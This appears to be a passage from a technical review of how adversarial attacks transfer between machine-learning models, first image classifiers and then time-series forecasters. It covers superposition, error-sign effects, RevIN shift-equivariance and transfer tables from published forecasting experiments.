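A third account is based on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them as directions that are not perpendicular. If three features lie 120° apart on a plane, raising one by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. This interference is usually harmless because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

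*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an artificial task. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network must pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers used the network's weights to calculate the perturbation that should work best, and PGD found nearly the same one (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one.

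They then trained networks from different random starts, compressing seven classes into two dimensions, and varied which inputs tended to be active together. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 33% when they were active in pairs, and 98% when each class tended to be active with its neighbours in a circle. A network makes smaller errors if features that are often active together interfere little with each other, so correlations in the data limit how it can arrange them. Two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks, even if one is a rotated copy of the other.

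The result for independent inputs distinguishes this account from the first. Both networks needed the same inputs for the same purpose, so if useful patterns in the data were the whole explanation, attacks should have transferred. They mostly failed to transfer, because the networks had packed the patterns together differently.

The evidence from images is less direct. On CIFAR-10, the researchers gave vision transformers a final layer that represented the ten classes in 2 to 10 dimensions. Interference between the class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of unrelated classes closely with 2 dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but only weakly with 10 (0.16). Networks trained from different random starts developed similar interference patterns, as the account requires, but these experiments examined the structure of attacks, not how often they transferred. Stevinson and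 colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and it probably matters most in networks with limited capacity.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Attacks often transfer between networks, and the networks don't need the same internal representations for this to happen. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes perturbations of the input from perturbations of the internal representation. For example, a network f(x) = w·φ(x) can compute exactly the same outputs as a second network that uses a rotated version of φ. Any perturbation of the input harms both equally, because their outputs are equal for every input. But the same perturbation added to each network's internal representation can affect them differently, because its direction relative to the weights differs between the two.

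For a random rotation in H dimensions, the transfer ratio of the best L2 attack on the representation averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). With 512 dimensions, the attack typically has about 3.5% of its intended effect, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues tested ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random initialization. Perturbations of the image worked about as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the attacked networks but rarely on others. They had some success at the first layer, where the networks' representations may not yet have diverged much. Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. However, attacks on internal layers transferred when the models' representations were closely aligned.

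The proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so it cannot explain why separately trained networks would learn similar functions. Shared patterns in the data could be the reason.

### Transfer across families, and its asymmetry

The best-supported explanation for transfer across model families is that the models rely on the same patterns in the data, since any architecture able to use a pattern can learn it. The relabelling results across five architectures support this directly. The superposition experiments on transfer compared networks of one design, so they do not establish that different architectures arrange their features alike. All the explanations allow for attacks that fail to transfer, because models may rely on different patterns or arrange their features differently, or the attack may exploit a weakness that the other model lacks.

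Researchers have done less direct testing of asymmetry, where attacks transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other. Ilyas and colleagues used one surrogate throughout, so they could not compare directions. Tramèr and colleagues offer a starting point with a thought experiment in which attacks should not transfer between two models that read separate halves of the input, but attacks computed on a model that reads the whole input should fool both.

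Suppose linear model A gives a weight of 1 to each of 100 inputs, and linear model B gives the same weight to only 50 of them. The cosine between their gradients is 0.71. With an L2 budget of 1, an attack computed on B moves A's output by 7.1, but an attack computed on A moves B's by only 5, because half of its squared length is on inputs that B does not use. With an L∞ budget of 1 per input, each attack moves the other model's output by 50, which is the full effect of a white-box attack on B but only half the effect of one on A. When models overlap only partly, the better surrogate can therefore depend on the budget and on whether transfer is measured as the change in output or as a share of the white-box effect.

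The L2 case resembles Shao and colleagues' explanation for vision transformers. A transformer that ignores fine patterns corresponds to B, so adversarial examples made on it should harm a convolutional network more than the convolutional network's examples harm the transformer. Coarse and fine patterns occupy the same pixels, so using more of the budget on one leaves less for the other, even under an L∞ limit. This is only an analogy with a linear model, and it does not explain the pairs in which the convolutional network was the better surrogate.

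### Beyond labels

Ilyas et al., Nakkiran, Tramèr et al. and Stevinson et al. all worked with classifiers. Gupta et al. proved their result for a model with a single numerical output, so it applies directly to a forecaster, but their experiments used classifiers and language models.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) study a task closer to forecasting. They train small networks to compress 100 numbers into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them, using mean squared error as the loss. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both. These experiments show that interference can damage numerical outputs, but Gorton and Lewis did not test whether an attack on one network also damages another.

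The argument from fragile patterns extends to numerical targets more easily than the experiments do. A linear forecaster fitted by least squares has weights Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and c is their covariance with the future value. It therefore also gives large weights to inputs that vary little but predict well, and two forecasters fitted to the same history would share those weights. A relabelling experiment could test the argument in neural forecasters. Researchers would perturb past windows until one model predicts a higher load, label the windows with that higher value, and check whether a new model trained only on those pairs can forecast from clean data.

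## What changes when both models are forecasters?

A forecaster's input gradient depends on whether its clean forecast was too high or too low. A perturbation can therefore shift two models' forecasts by the same amount and still increase one model's error while reducing the other's, which has no close parallel between two classifiers.

There is little theory on transfer between two forecasters. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) called attacks on regression, the prediction of numerical values, a critical but understudied problem. The derivations and worked examples below are original, except for results credited to particular papers.

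### The errors are part of the gradient

If a forecaster takes L input values and predicts H steps, the sensitivities of its forecasts to its inputs form an H × L matrix, the Jacobian J. The entry in row h and column i is the rate at which forecast h changes with input i. In a linear forecaster, J is the weight matrix.

Let e = ŷ − y be the list of errors, positive where the forecast is too high. The gradient of the summed squared error is

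∇ₓ Σ e_h² = 2Jᵀe.

Each input's entry is the sum of its effects on every forecast step, each weighted by the current error at that step. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives the same expression for regression models in general.

The gradient of cross-entropy has a similar form. It sums the sensitivities of the classifier's raw scores to the input, each weighted by that label's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. A predicted probability can only be too low for the correct label and too high for any other. Two classifiers therefore err in the same direction on every label, whereas one forecaster can be too high when another is too low.

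For a forecast of a single step, J has one row of weights, w, and the gradient is 2e·w. The gradient alignment between two such forecasters is the cosine between their weights if their errors have the same sign, and minus that cosine if they don't. The size of the errors doesn't affect the alignment.

### When an attack improves the target's forecast

Suppose the true value is 10.0, the surrogate forecasts 10.2 and the target forecasts 9.8. The attacker computes a perturbation that raises the surrogate's forecast, and the same perturbation raises the target's forecast by the same amount.

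| | Clean forecast | Squared error | After a rise of 0.1 | After a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 10.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Target | 9.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The small rise more than doubles the surrogate's squared error but cuts the target's by three-quarters. The larger rise increases both errors because it pushes the target's forecast too far past the true value.

Moving a forecast with clean error e by d changes its squared error by 2ed + d². The first term is negative when the forecast moves towards the truth, but the second is always positive and grows faster with d. For the target above, e is −0.2, so a rise in the forecast increases its squared error only if the rise exceeds 0.4, twice the size of the clean error. With several forecast steps, the second term becomes ‖Jδ‖², the squared length of the whole change in the forecast.

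Opposite errors would be a serious obstacle to transfer if they were common. But forecasters of the same series share the part of the error that neither could have avoided. If an unexpected cold spell raises demand, both load forecasts will probably be too low. If the two errors follow a joint normal distribution with average zero and correlation ρ, they have the same sign with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

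If two forecasters' errors are jointly normal with mean zero, they have the same sign 67% of the time when their correlation is 0.5 and 86% of the time when it is 0.9. The errors of two accurate forecasters should share a sign more often than those of two poor ones, because most of the error that remains comes from events neither could predict.

Over several steps, agreement in sign is not enough. Take two forecasters with identical sensitivities. Their forecast for hour 1 responds to two inputs with weights (0.2, 0.5), and their forecast for hour 2 with weights (0.4, 0.6). The surrogate's errors are +4 and −1 MW, and the target's are +1 and −1 MW, so they agree in sign at both hours. The surrogate's gradient is proportional to

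4·(0.2, 0.5) − 1·(0.4, 0.6) = (0.4, 1.4),

so the attacker raises both inputs. The target's gradient is proportional to (−0.2, −0.1), so raising both inputs helps it. With a rise of 0.1 in each input, the surrogate's summed squared error grows from 17 to 17.37, and the target's falls from 2 to 1.95. The surrogate's large error at hour 1 dominates its gradient, while the target's errors are equally large at both hours.

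An attack on the mean absolute error uses only the signs of the errors, so it gives every forecast step the same weight. Su and colleagues describe one such attack, the Adversarial Time Series Generator, which is FGSM with mean absolute error as the loss. In this example it would lower both inputs, while ordinary FGSM would raise both on the same surrogate. For a single-step forecast, the two losses always give the same FGSM perturbation.

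### How far a perturbation carries between two linear forecasters

When both forecasts err in the same direction, transfer depends on the models' sensitivities, as in the general first-order argument. For example, two linear forecasters each predict one step from three readings. A has weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and B has weights (1.2, −0.4, 0.2). Both forecasts are too high, and the attack budget is ε = 0.1.

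Under an L∞ budget, the attacker raises each reading by 0.1 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.1 if its weight is negative. The table shows how much this raises each forecast, which is also the absolute error it adds.

| Attack computed on | Direction of the changes | Rise in A's forecast | Rise in B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up, up, up | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | up, down, up | 0.04 | 0.18 |

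The transfer ratio from A to B is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. From B to A it is 0.04/0.10, or 0.40. The two attacks differ in sign only on the second reading, which accounts for 30% of A's total weight and 22% of B's, so the wrong sign weakens a transferred attack more on A.

Under an L2 budget, the ratio is the cosine between the two sets of weights, which is 0.66 in both directions. The absolute harm still differs because B is about twice as sensitive as A overall. An attack computed on A raises B's forecast by 0.084, while one computed on B raises A's by 0.041.

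If B's clean forecast had instead been 0.2 too low, the L∞ attack from A would have halved its absolute error, and the transfer ratio would have been −0.56.

The ratio also depends on the error measure. If B forecasts 0.2 too high, the attack from A adds 0.050 to its squared error and the white-box attack adds 0.104, a ratio of 0.48, compared with 0.56 in absolute error. If B's clean forecast is exactly right, the squared-error ratio is 0.56², or 0.31. For linear forecasters with errors on the same side, the squared-error ratio always lies between the absolute-error ratio and its square. Transfer therefore looks weaker in squared error, most of all when the target's clean forecasts are accurate.

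### Attacking without knowing the future

An attacker who doesn't know the true future values cannot compute the forecast error e. The usual substitute for those values is the surrogate's own forecast on the clean input. This makes every error zero at the start of the attack, so the gradient 2Jᵀe is also zero, however sensitive the model is.

This is why FGSM produces no perturbation here and the attack needs a random start, which Balda and colleagues also use. BIM fails too because it starts from the clean input, and the momentum method would have to divide zero by zero.

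The random start also determines which way the forecast moves. If it changes the surrogate's forecast slightly, the gradient points towards a larger change in the same direction. For forecaster A, a start of (0.05, −0.02, 0.01) raises the forecast by 0.021, so the attack then raises all three readings by the full 0.1. A start of (0.02, −0.05, 0.01) lowers the forecast by 0.003, so the attack lowers all three. Both attacks move the forecast equally far from its clean value, but at first only one of them increases the error against the truth.

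The attacker can also compute the perturbation directly from J. Balda and colleagues show that, under an L2 budget and a linear approximation, the largest change in the output comes from δ = ±ε·v, where v is the unit-length input direction to which the outputs as a whole respond most (the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue). The formula doesn't determine the sign, for the same reason that the random start doesn't. In a linear forecaster, repeated gradient steps under an L2 budget lead to the same answer, because each step multiplies the perturbation's component along v by more than any other component.

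Storing J is impractical for large images. Balda and colleagues count about 8 × 10¹¹ entries for one colour picture passed through an autoencoder, a model that reconstructs its input. For a forecaster that reads 168 hourly loads and predicts 24, J has only 4,032 entries. The L∞ version is harder in general, because the best combination of signs has to suit all the forecast steps together. It is trivial for a single step, because the change to each reading takes the sign of that reading's weight.

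An attacker who doesn't know the true value has to guess which direction will increase the target's error. Suppose the target's clean error is 0.2 and the attack moves its forecast by 0.1, up or down with equal probability. The absolute error becomes 0.3 or 0.1, so on average it doesn't change. The squared error becomes 0.09 or 0.01, an average of 0.05 compared with 0.04 before. The attack therefore raises MSE by 25% but leaves MAE unchanged. The average absolute error rises only if the movement is larger than the clean error, and it rises by the difference. A movement of 0.5, for example, would produce absolute errors of 0.7 or 0.3, an average increase of 0.3.

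An experiment that gives the attacker the true values can therefore overstate the danger. Suppose the surrogate's and the target's errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the attack moves the target's forecast by a small fixed amount. On average, an attacker who knows the true values adds about 71% of that amount to the target's absolute error, while one who guesses the direction adds nothing. The advantage of knowing the true values shrinks as the movement becomes large compared with the target's error without the attack.

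The attacker can try to predict which direction to push the forecast rather than guess. In the Attack Direction Judgment Method, which Su and colleagues review, the loss is the forecast multiplied by +1 or −1, and its gradient isn't zero at the clean input. One support vector machine selects the windows worth attacking and another predicts the sign. An attacker who profits only from forecasts that are too high already knows which sign to use.

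### What published theory covers

The closest published theory of transfer between models with numerical outputs comes from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*. They measure every attack from the clean output. Their first measure, α₁, divides the change that a transfer attack causes in the target's output by the change that a white-box attack causes. For small perturbations under an L2 budget, with ordinary distance as the loss, it is

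α₁ = ‖J_t v_s‖ / ‖J_t‖,

where v_s is the surrogate's most sensitive direction and ‖J_t‖ is the largest change that any unit-length perturbation can cause in the target's output. For a forecast of one step, α₁ is the size of the cosine between the weights, so it is 0.66 for A and B.

When the models forecast several steps ahead, α₁ can depend on which one is the surrogate. Suppose one forecaster's prediction for hour 1 responds to the first input with weight 1, and its prediction for hour 2 responds to the second input with weight 0.9. A second forecaster has the same structure with weights 0.5 and 1. An attack computed on the first forecaster perturbs only the first input, where that model is most sensitive, so it has half the effect of a white-box attack on the second. An attack computed on the second forecaster perturbs only the second input, for the same reason, and has 90% of the white-box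 effect on the first. This asymmetry arises even under an L2 budget, because the attacker perturbs the input only along the surrogate's most sensitive direction.

α₁ records how much the target's output moves but not which way. Liang and colleagues therefore add a second measure, α₂, for whether the changes in the two models' outputs turn together from one input to the next. Their main theorem relates extended versions of both measures to a distance between the models' Jacobians. The distance is what remains after the best linear adjustment of one model's outputs, and it shrinks as transfer becomes stronger and more consistent. The exact formula also needs the models' less sensitive directions, which an ordinary attack never explores.

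They tested the theory on a synthetic regression task with 50 inputs and 10 outputs. They trained small networks, then made surrogates by randomly changing a trained network's weights by increasing amounts. The distance between Jacobians tracked how well a surrogate with a new linear output layer could learn the task, and attacks transferred similarly well in both directions. This symmetry may be partly because both models were networks with one hidden layer, trained on the same data.

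The theory leaves out the sign of the error. α₁ lies between 0 and 1, so it can't show that an attack improved a forecast. In the example with a true value of 10.0, the attack that cut the target's squared error by three-quarters would count as full transfer. To predict whether an attack will harm the forecast's user, we also need the target's errors.

### A shift that normalised forecasters all follow

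Many forecasters have one sensitivity in common by design. The average level of a series can drift after training, so developers often remove each window's own level before the network reads it and restore it afterwards. The usual method, reversible instance normalisation or RevIN, subtracts the window's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. The network g makes its forecast on this scale, and the last step reverses the operation:

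ŷ = σ·g((x − μ)/σ) + μ.

That last step lets the model forecast at the right offset and scale, as *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) explains. *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) reports that almost all recent forecasting models use RevIN. Four of the six foundation models that Zhang and colleagues attacked use it: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai.

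When a forecaster uses RevIN, adding a constant c to every reading in the window raises the mean by c and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the network receives the same normalized input. Its output doesn't change, and restoring the mean raises every forecast step by c. This property, f(x + c) = f(x) + c, is called shift-equivariance. It holds for any network, so a constant shift transfers fully between a convolutional forecaster and a transformer if both use RevIN, and the attacker needs no surrogate to find it.

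In a neural forecaster with RevIN, each row of J sums to 1. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) proves the equivalent result for linear models. With RevIN, the weights for each forecast step must sum to 1. The same holds for NLinear, a linear forecaster that subtracts the window's last reading instead of its mean, then adds it back to the forecast.

Forecasters share a weakness to uniform shifts, in which an attacker adds the same amount to every reading, but the effect is small. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the largest such shift is ε, and it adds at most ε to the error at any step. It may even reduce the error by moving the forecast toward the true value. A white-box attack on one step of a linear forecaster can move the forecast by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When the weights sum to 1, this is at least ε, and it equals ε only if no weight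 is negative. For example, a forecaster that repeats the last reading can never be moved by more than ε. One that extends a straight line through the last two readings has weights of −1 and 2, so moving those readings in opposite directions can shift its next forecast by 3ε.

All of forecaster A's weights are positive, so the best L∞ attack on A shifted every input by the same amount, ε. Forecaster B's weights, like A's, sum to 1, so this shift moved B's forecast by exactly ε. The apparent transfer of 0.56 from A to B therefore required no knowledge of A. The attack computed on B, which exploits a negative weight, transferred less well to A.

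An evaluator should test constant shifts in both directions as well as random noise. If a transfer attack moves a normalised forecaster's predictions by no more than ε, an attacker could have moved them as far by adding a constant offset to every reading.

RevIN also makes forecasters follow changes of scale. Stretching the window around its mean by 1% stretches the forecast around that mean by 1%. Suppose the mean is 100 MW, the readings range from 80 to 120 MW, and the forecast is 110 MW. The stretch then requires a budget ε of 0.2 MW, the largest change to any reading, and moves the forecast by 0.1 MW. Stretching can move the forecast by more than ε only when the forecast lies further from the mean than any reading in the window.

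Under an L2 budget, a constant shift is much weaker because the attacker has to spread it over every reading. With 96 readings, a shift of L2 length ε moves the forecast by about a tenth of ε. The shared direction also adds little to gradient alignment in long windows. If two forecasters have weights of L2 length 1 that sum to 1, it contributes only 1/96 to the cosine between their weight vectors, so any strong alignment must come from what the models learned.

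Linear forecasters with different designs learn nearly the same model. Toner and Darlow trained four designs to predict the next 336 hours of electricity transformer data from the previous 720 hourly readings. One separated the trend from the remainder, and another worked on the frequencies in the series. All four learned almost the same weights as ordinary least squares with the same kind of normalisation, because the designs can represent almost the same functions and the squared error of a linear model has a single minimum if the data are varied enough. Toner and Darlow compared weights and forecasts, not attacks, but near-identical weights imply that any perturbation would transfer almost completely, even between forecasters with different names.

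Neural networks have no such guarantee, even when the task is linear. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) studies transformers that read a set of example inputs and outputs and predict the output for a new input, which least squares can also do. The attacker alters some of the examples to steer the prediction towards a chosen number. The researchers computed attacks on each method and gave the altered examples to both. The two methods' predictions tended to differ more when the attack was computed on the transformer, and more again when the chosen number was further outside the normal range. This suggests that the transformers had weaknesses that least squares did not share, although a gap between predictions is not a transfer ratio.

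## What have experiments between forecasting models found?

Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies that tried attacks built against one forecaster on others and reported the damage for each pair. Mode and Hoque tested three small networks in 2020, and Su and colleagues tested four newer designs in 2026. Attacks usually transferred in both studies, but the transfer ratio ranged from almost zero to above 1.

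Both studies tested conditions that favored the attacker. The surrogate and the target trained on the same data and took the same input variables, and the attacks used the true future values. Sharing inputs probably helps the attacker a good deal. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022), an attack designed for a multi-series model was about three times as effective as one transferred from a single-series model.

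### Three small networks

Mode and Hoque compared a convolutional network (CNN) with two recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. The recurrent networks were a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a gated recurrent unit network (GRU), which has a similar but simpler design. The researchers trained all three to forecast a household's power use from the previous 14 hours of data and Google's opening share price from the previous 60 days. They then ran FGSM and BIM on each network with ε = 0.2 and fed the perturbed inputs to the other two.

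The table shows the percentage by which each attack raised the target's RMSE. An attack is white-box where the surrogate and the target are the same.

| Target | Surrogate | Power, FGSM | Power, BIM | Stock, FGSM | Stock, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | CNN | 19.9 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| CNN | LSTM | 8.3 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 18.6 |
| CNN | GRU | 9.2 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| LSTM | LSTM | 12.3 | 22.9 | 12.9 | 27.2 |
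| LSTM | CNN | 10.2 | 18.7 | 16.9 | 24.1 |
| LSTM | GRU | 6.6 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 16.3 |
| GRU | GRU | 11.0 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 28.9 |
| GRU | CNN | 10.8 | 18.1 | 16.2 | 23.4 |
| GRU | LSTM | 7.5 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 16.4 |

Every transferred attack increased the target's error. On the power data, BIM examples computed on the CNN raised the LSTM's RMSE by 18.7%, compared with 22.9% for examples computed on the LSTM itself. Dividing the first increase by the second gives a transfer ratio of 0.82. Across all model pairs and both datasets, BIM's transfer ratio ranged from 0.51 to 0.89.

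The CNN was a better surrogate for the LSTM and the GRU than they were for each other, on both datasets and with both attacks, even though the LSTM and the GRU belong to the same family. In some of Djilani and colleagues' tests on tabular data, a surrogate from another family also worked better than one from the target's own family. However, Mode and Hoque report results for only one trained network of each kind, so the CNN's advantage may be specific to the one they trained.

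On the stock data, FGSM examples from the CNN did more damage to the LSTM (16.9%) than FGSM on the LSTM itself (12.9%), a transfer ratio of 1.31. The same reversal occurred with the GRU. This mostly reflects how poorly FGSM's single large step works on these networks. Mode and Hoque also found that FGSM was of little use against the recurrent networks at larger budgets, while BIM's damage kept growing. Dividing by BIM's white-box result on the LSTM (27.2%) instead lowers the ratio for the transferred FGSM examples to 0.62.

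The researchers did not test random noise, so some of the damage may also have nothing to do with the surrogate. If they scaled the data to run from 0 to 1, as is common, a change of 0.2 is large, and random noise of that size could noticeably harm a forecast. But noise cannot easily explain why some surrogates' examples did more damage than others. On the power data, the CNN's examples raised the LSTM's error by 10.2%, while the GRU's examples raised it by only 6.6%, even though FGSM moves every value by the same amount whichever network supplies the gradient.

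The percentages also depend heavily on the forecasting task. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues attacked an LSTM on the same household records, averaged by day instead of by hour. White-box FGSM with ε = 0.2 raised its RMSE by 297.79%, compared with 12.3% in the hourly test. Both studies used the same FGSM formula, so the different data and model and the low clean RMSE (0.076 on values scaled from 0 to 1) are more likely causes of the difference than the attack algorithms, which Krishan and colleagues credit. A 10% rise in a transfer test could therefore be most of the possible damage for one forecaster and a tiny fraction for another.

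Krishan and colleagues call their attacks transferable, by which they mean that the method can be repeated on new data. They attacked a second LSTM, which predicts when hard disks will fail, by computing new perturbations on that model rather than reusing any from another model.

### One change for each reading

A forecaster that runs every hour with a 96-hour lookback window uses most readings in 96 successive forecasts. Standard attacks compute a separate perturbation for each window, so they might raise Monday's noon reading in one forecast and lower it in the next. Someone who tampers with a meter or a stored record cannot do this, because the reading has a single value once the system has recorded it.

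Su and colleagues therefore require each reading to carry the same perturbation in every window that contains it, and call the results temporally unified perturbations. This rule suits an attacker who alters the data at its source. An attacker who can rewrite the whole window each time the system sends it to the model would not have to follow the rule, but might be easier to detect because old readings would keep changing.

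Each model read 96 time steps and predicted the next 96. The four models came from different families:

- FreTS applies fully connected layers to the frequencies in a series.
- SegRNN is a recurrent network that reads the series in segments.
- TimesNet is a convolutional network that rearranges the series into two dimensions.
- iTransformer is a transformer.

The three datasets contained measurements of electricity transformers (ETT), electricity consumption, and road occupancy (Traffic). The attacks could change each reading by at most 10%, so readings near zero could hardly change.

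The researchers adapted all the existing attacks to the rule as they did BIM, by choosing one window's value at random. This weakens the attacks, because neighbouring changes come from different windows and no longer work together. Their own attack, MI-TGAM, obeys the rule from the start:

1. Cut the series, with its current perturbations, into overlapping windows and compute the surrogate's input gradient for each window.
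2. For each reading, add up the gradient entries from every window that contains it.
3. Rescale the sum and add it to a running total from earlier rounds, as in the momentum method.
4. Move the reading by 1% of its value in the direction that the total indicates, staying within the 10% limit.
5. Repeat until there have been ten rounds.

Because of step 2, the perturbation of a reading can depend on data from as many as 191 steps later. The last window containing the reading extends 95 steps beyond it, and the loss for that window uses the true values for another 96 steps. An attacker therefore could not run MI-TGAM in this form on live readings, though it can test how vulnerable a model is on past data.

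### Average damage, and a substitute for noise

The table shows the average percentage rise in MSE. The last column is for Bayesian optimisation, which tries candidate perturbations instead of following gradients.

| Data | FGSM, white-box | FGSM, transferred | MI-TGAM, white-box | MI-TGAM, transferred | Bayesian search, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 6.1 | 4.28 | 10.9 | 6.48 | 0.95 |
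| Electricity | 8.0 | 4.39 | 25.7 | 7.99 | 0.05 |
| Traffic | 3.1 | 0.58 | 9.5 | 2.09 | −0.95 |

Transferred FGSM attacks did about 70% as much damage as white-box ones on ETT, but less than 20% as much on Traffic. Transferred MI-TGAM attacks did more damage than transferred FGSM attacks on all three datasets. But MI-TGAM is also stronger in the white-box setting, so its ratio of transferred to white-box damage was higher than FGSM's only on Traffic.

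The Bayesian search is a rough substitute for the random-noise test that Su and colleagues left out. The search had almost the same effect on a given target whichever model it used. On ETT, for example, iTransformer's MSE rose by 1.6% whether the search used iTransformer itself or any of the other three models. The search evidently found almost nothing specific to the surrogate. The substitute is imperfect because the paper doesn't give the size of the perturbations, which may have been smaller than FGSM's.

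Compared with this baseline, most of the transferred damage on ETT and the electricity data seems to come from the surrogate's gradients. Attacks on Traffic also seem to transfer slightly better than in the raw figures. FGSM's added effect there, measured from the Bayesian search instead of from clean data, was about 1.5 percentage points when transferred and 4.1 in a white-box attack, a ratio of 0.37.

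Almost any change to the input seems to have improved SegRNN's forecasts on Traffic, perhaps because it partly corrected a systematic error. FGSM examples computed on TimesNet lowered SegRNN's MSE by 3.1%, the Bayesian search lowered it by 3.8% whichever model it used, and even white-box PGD on SegRNN lowered it by 0.8%. The improvement from the TimesNet examples is therefore weak evidence that the two models' errors lay on opposite sides of the true values.

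The loss used to craft an attack also affected how well it transferred. The Adversarial Time Series Generator, which is FGSM with absolute error as its loss, transferred slightly better than ordinary FGSM on all three datasets when measured by MAE, but slightly worse on all three when measured by MSE.

### Which pairs transferred

The results behind these averages vary widely between pairs of models. The next table shows the percentage change in each target's MSE under MI-TGAM, with white-box results in italics.

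| Data | Surrogate | FreTS | SegRNN | TimesNet | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | FreTS | *10.5* | 9.2 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| ETT | SegRNN | 8.7 | *10.6* | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| ETT | TimesNet | 3.7 | 3.6 | *13.8* | 4.3 |
| ETT | iTransformer | 6.8 | 5.8 | 1.5 | *8.1* |
| Electricity | FreTS | *15.5* | 12.9 | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| Electricity | SegRNN | 13.2 | *14.8* | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| Electricity | TimesNet | 5.4 | 4.2 | *24.2* | 7.6 |
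| Electricity | iTransformer | 7.8 | 5.6 | 0.1 | *55.6* |
| Traffic | FreTS | *8.5* | −0.1 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Traffic | SegRNN | 5.2 | *4.0* | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Traffic | TimesNet | 2.2 | −2.7 | *15.5* | 3.1 |
| Traffic | iTransformer | 4.3 | −1.3 | 2.2 | *11.4* |

FreTS and SegRNN were the best surrogates. On ETT and the electricity data, attacks computed on either one did at least 83% as much damage to the other as a white-box attack did, although only SegRNN is recurrent.

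Transfer to iTransformer appeared strong on ETT and weak on the electricity data. On ETT, attacks from FreTS and SegRNN did more damage than an MI-TGAM attack computed on iTransformer itself, so iTransformer's own gradients were a poor guide to its weaknesses. On the electricity data, the white-box attack raised its MSE by 55.6%, and the attack from FreTS raised it by 17.5%. The transfer ratio is only 0.31, yet 17.5% is the largest transferred damage in the table. A low ratio can mean that the target is extremely fragile under white-box attack.

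TimesNet was vulnerable to white-box attacks on all three datasets but was much harder to attack through a surrogate. On the electricity data, the attack computed on iTransformer raised TimesNet's MSE by 0.1%, compared with 24.2% for the white-box attack. On ETT, iTransformer was such a poor surrogate that MI-TGAM raised TimesNet's MAE by only 0.6%, less than the 1.1% from the Bayesian search.

These results cannot show whether attacks transfer better within a family than between families, because each family had only one model. Su and colleagues also did not attack a separately trained copy of any model, so it is unclear how well an attack would transfer even between two identical designs. They did not measure gradient alignment or smoothness. Demontis and colleagues found that simple classifiers made better surrogates on average. FreTS and SegRNN are fairly simple networks, but two models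 are too few to show that the same holds for forecasters.

On Traffic, FGSM, BIM and the momentum method did the same average damage as one another to two decimal places, in both the white-box and the transfer tests. This is probably because the gradient's signs hardly changed during the ten steps, so taking several steps did no more damage than taking one. If so, the models' gradients probably pointed in different directions from the start, and rough loss surfaces were not the main obstacle to transfer on Traffic.

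PGD did less damage than BIM on average on every dataset, but the settings explain most of the difference. BIM starts from the clean reading and takes ten steps of 1%, enough to reach the 10% limit. PGD takes the same steps from a random starting point, so a reading that starts 6% off in the wrong direction can end only 4% from its clean value in the right direction. If the gradient signs stay constant, PGD moves readings 75% as far as BIM on average. This is close to the results on ETT, where PGD did about 73% as much white-box damage as BIM and 74% as much transferred damage. These tests therefore don't show that a random start harms transfer.

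### What happens without the rule

The random choice among windows had severely weakened the older attacks, so the researchers also tested them without the one-change rule, but only on Traffic with TimesNet as the surrogate. MI-TGAM still followed the rule. The table compares some of the results, again as percentage changes in MSE.

| Attack computed on TimesNet | TimesNet | FreTS | SegRNN | iTransformer |
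|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the rule | 3.8 | 0.9 | −3.1 | 1.2 |
| FGSM without it | 85.9 | 1.5 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Attack Direction Judgment Method without it | 105.3 | 0.3 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Bayesian search without it | 0.4 | 0.3 | −3.7 | 0.4 |
| MI-TGAM | 15.5 | 2.2 | −2.7 | 3.1 |

Dropping the rule made FGSM about 23 times as damaging to TimesNet, but added less than one percentage point to the damage it did to any other model. The random choice therefore explains the weak white-box results but not the weak transfer.

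The Attack Direction Judgment Method, which pushes the forecast up or down without using the true values, did the most damage to TimesNet but hardly more damage than the Bayesian search to the other models. These attacks seem to have mostly exploited weaknesses particular to TimesNet. MI-TGAM did less than a fifth as much damage to TimesNet as unrestricted FGSM, but it transferred better to the other three models.

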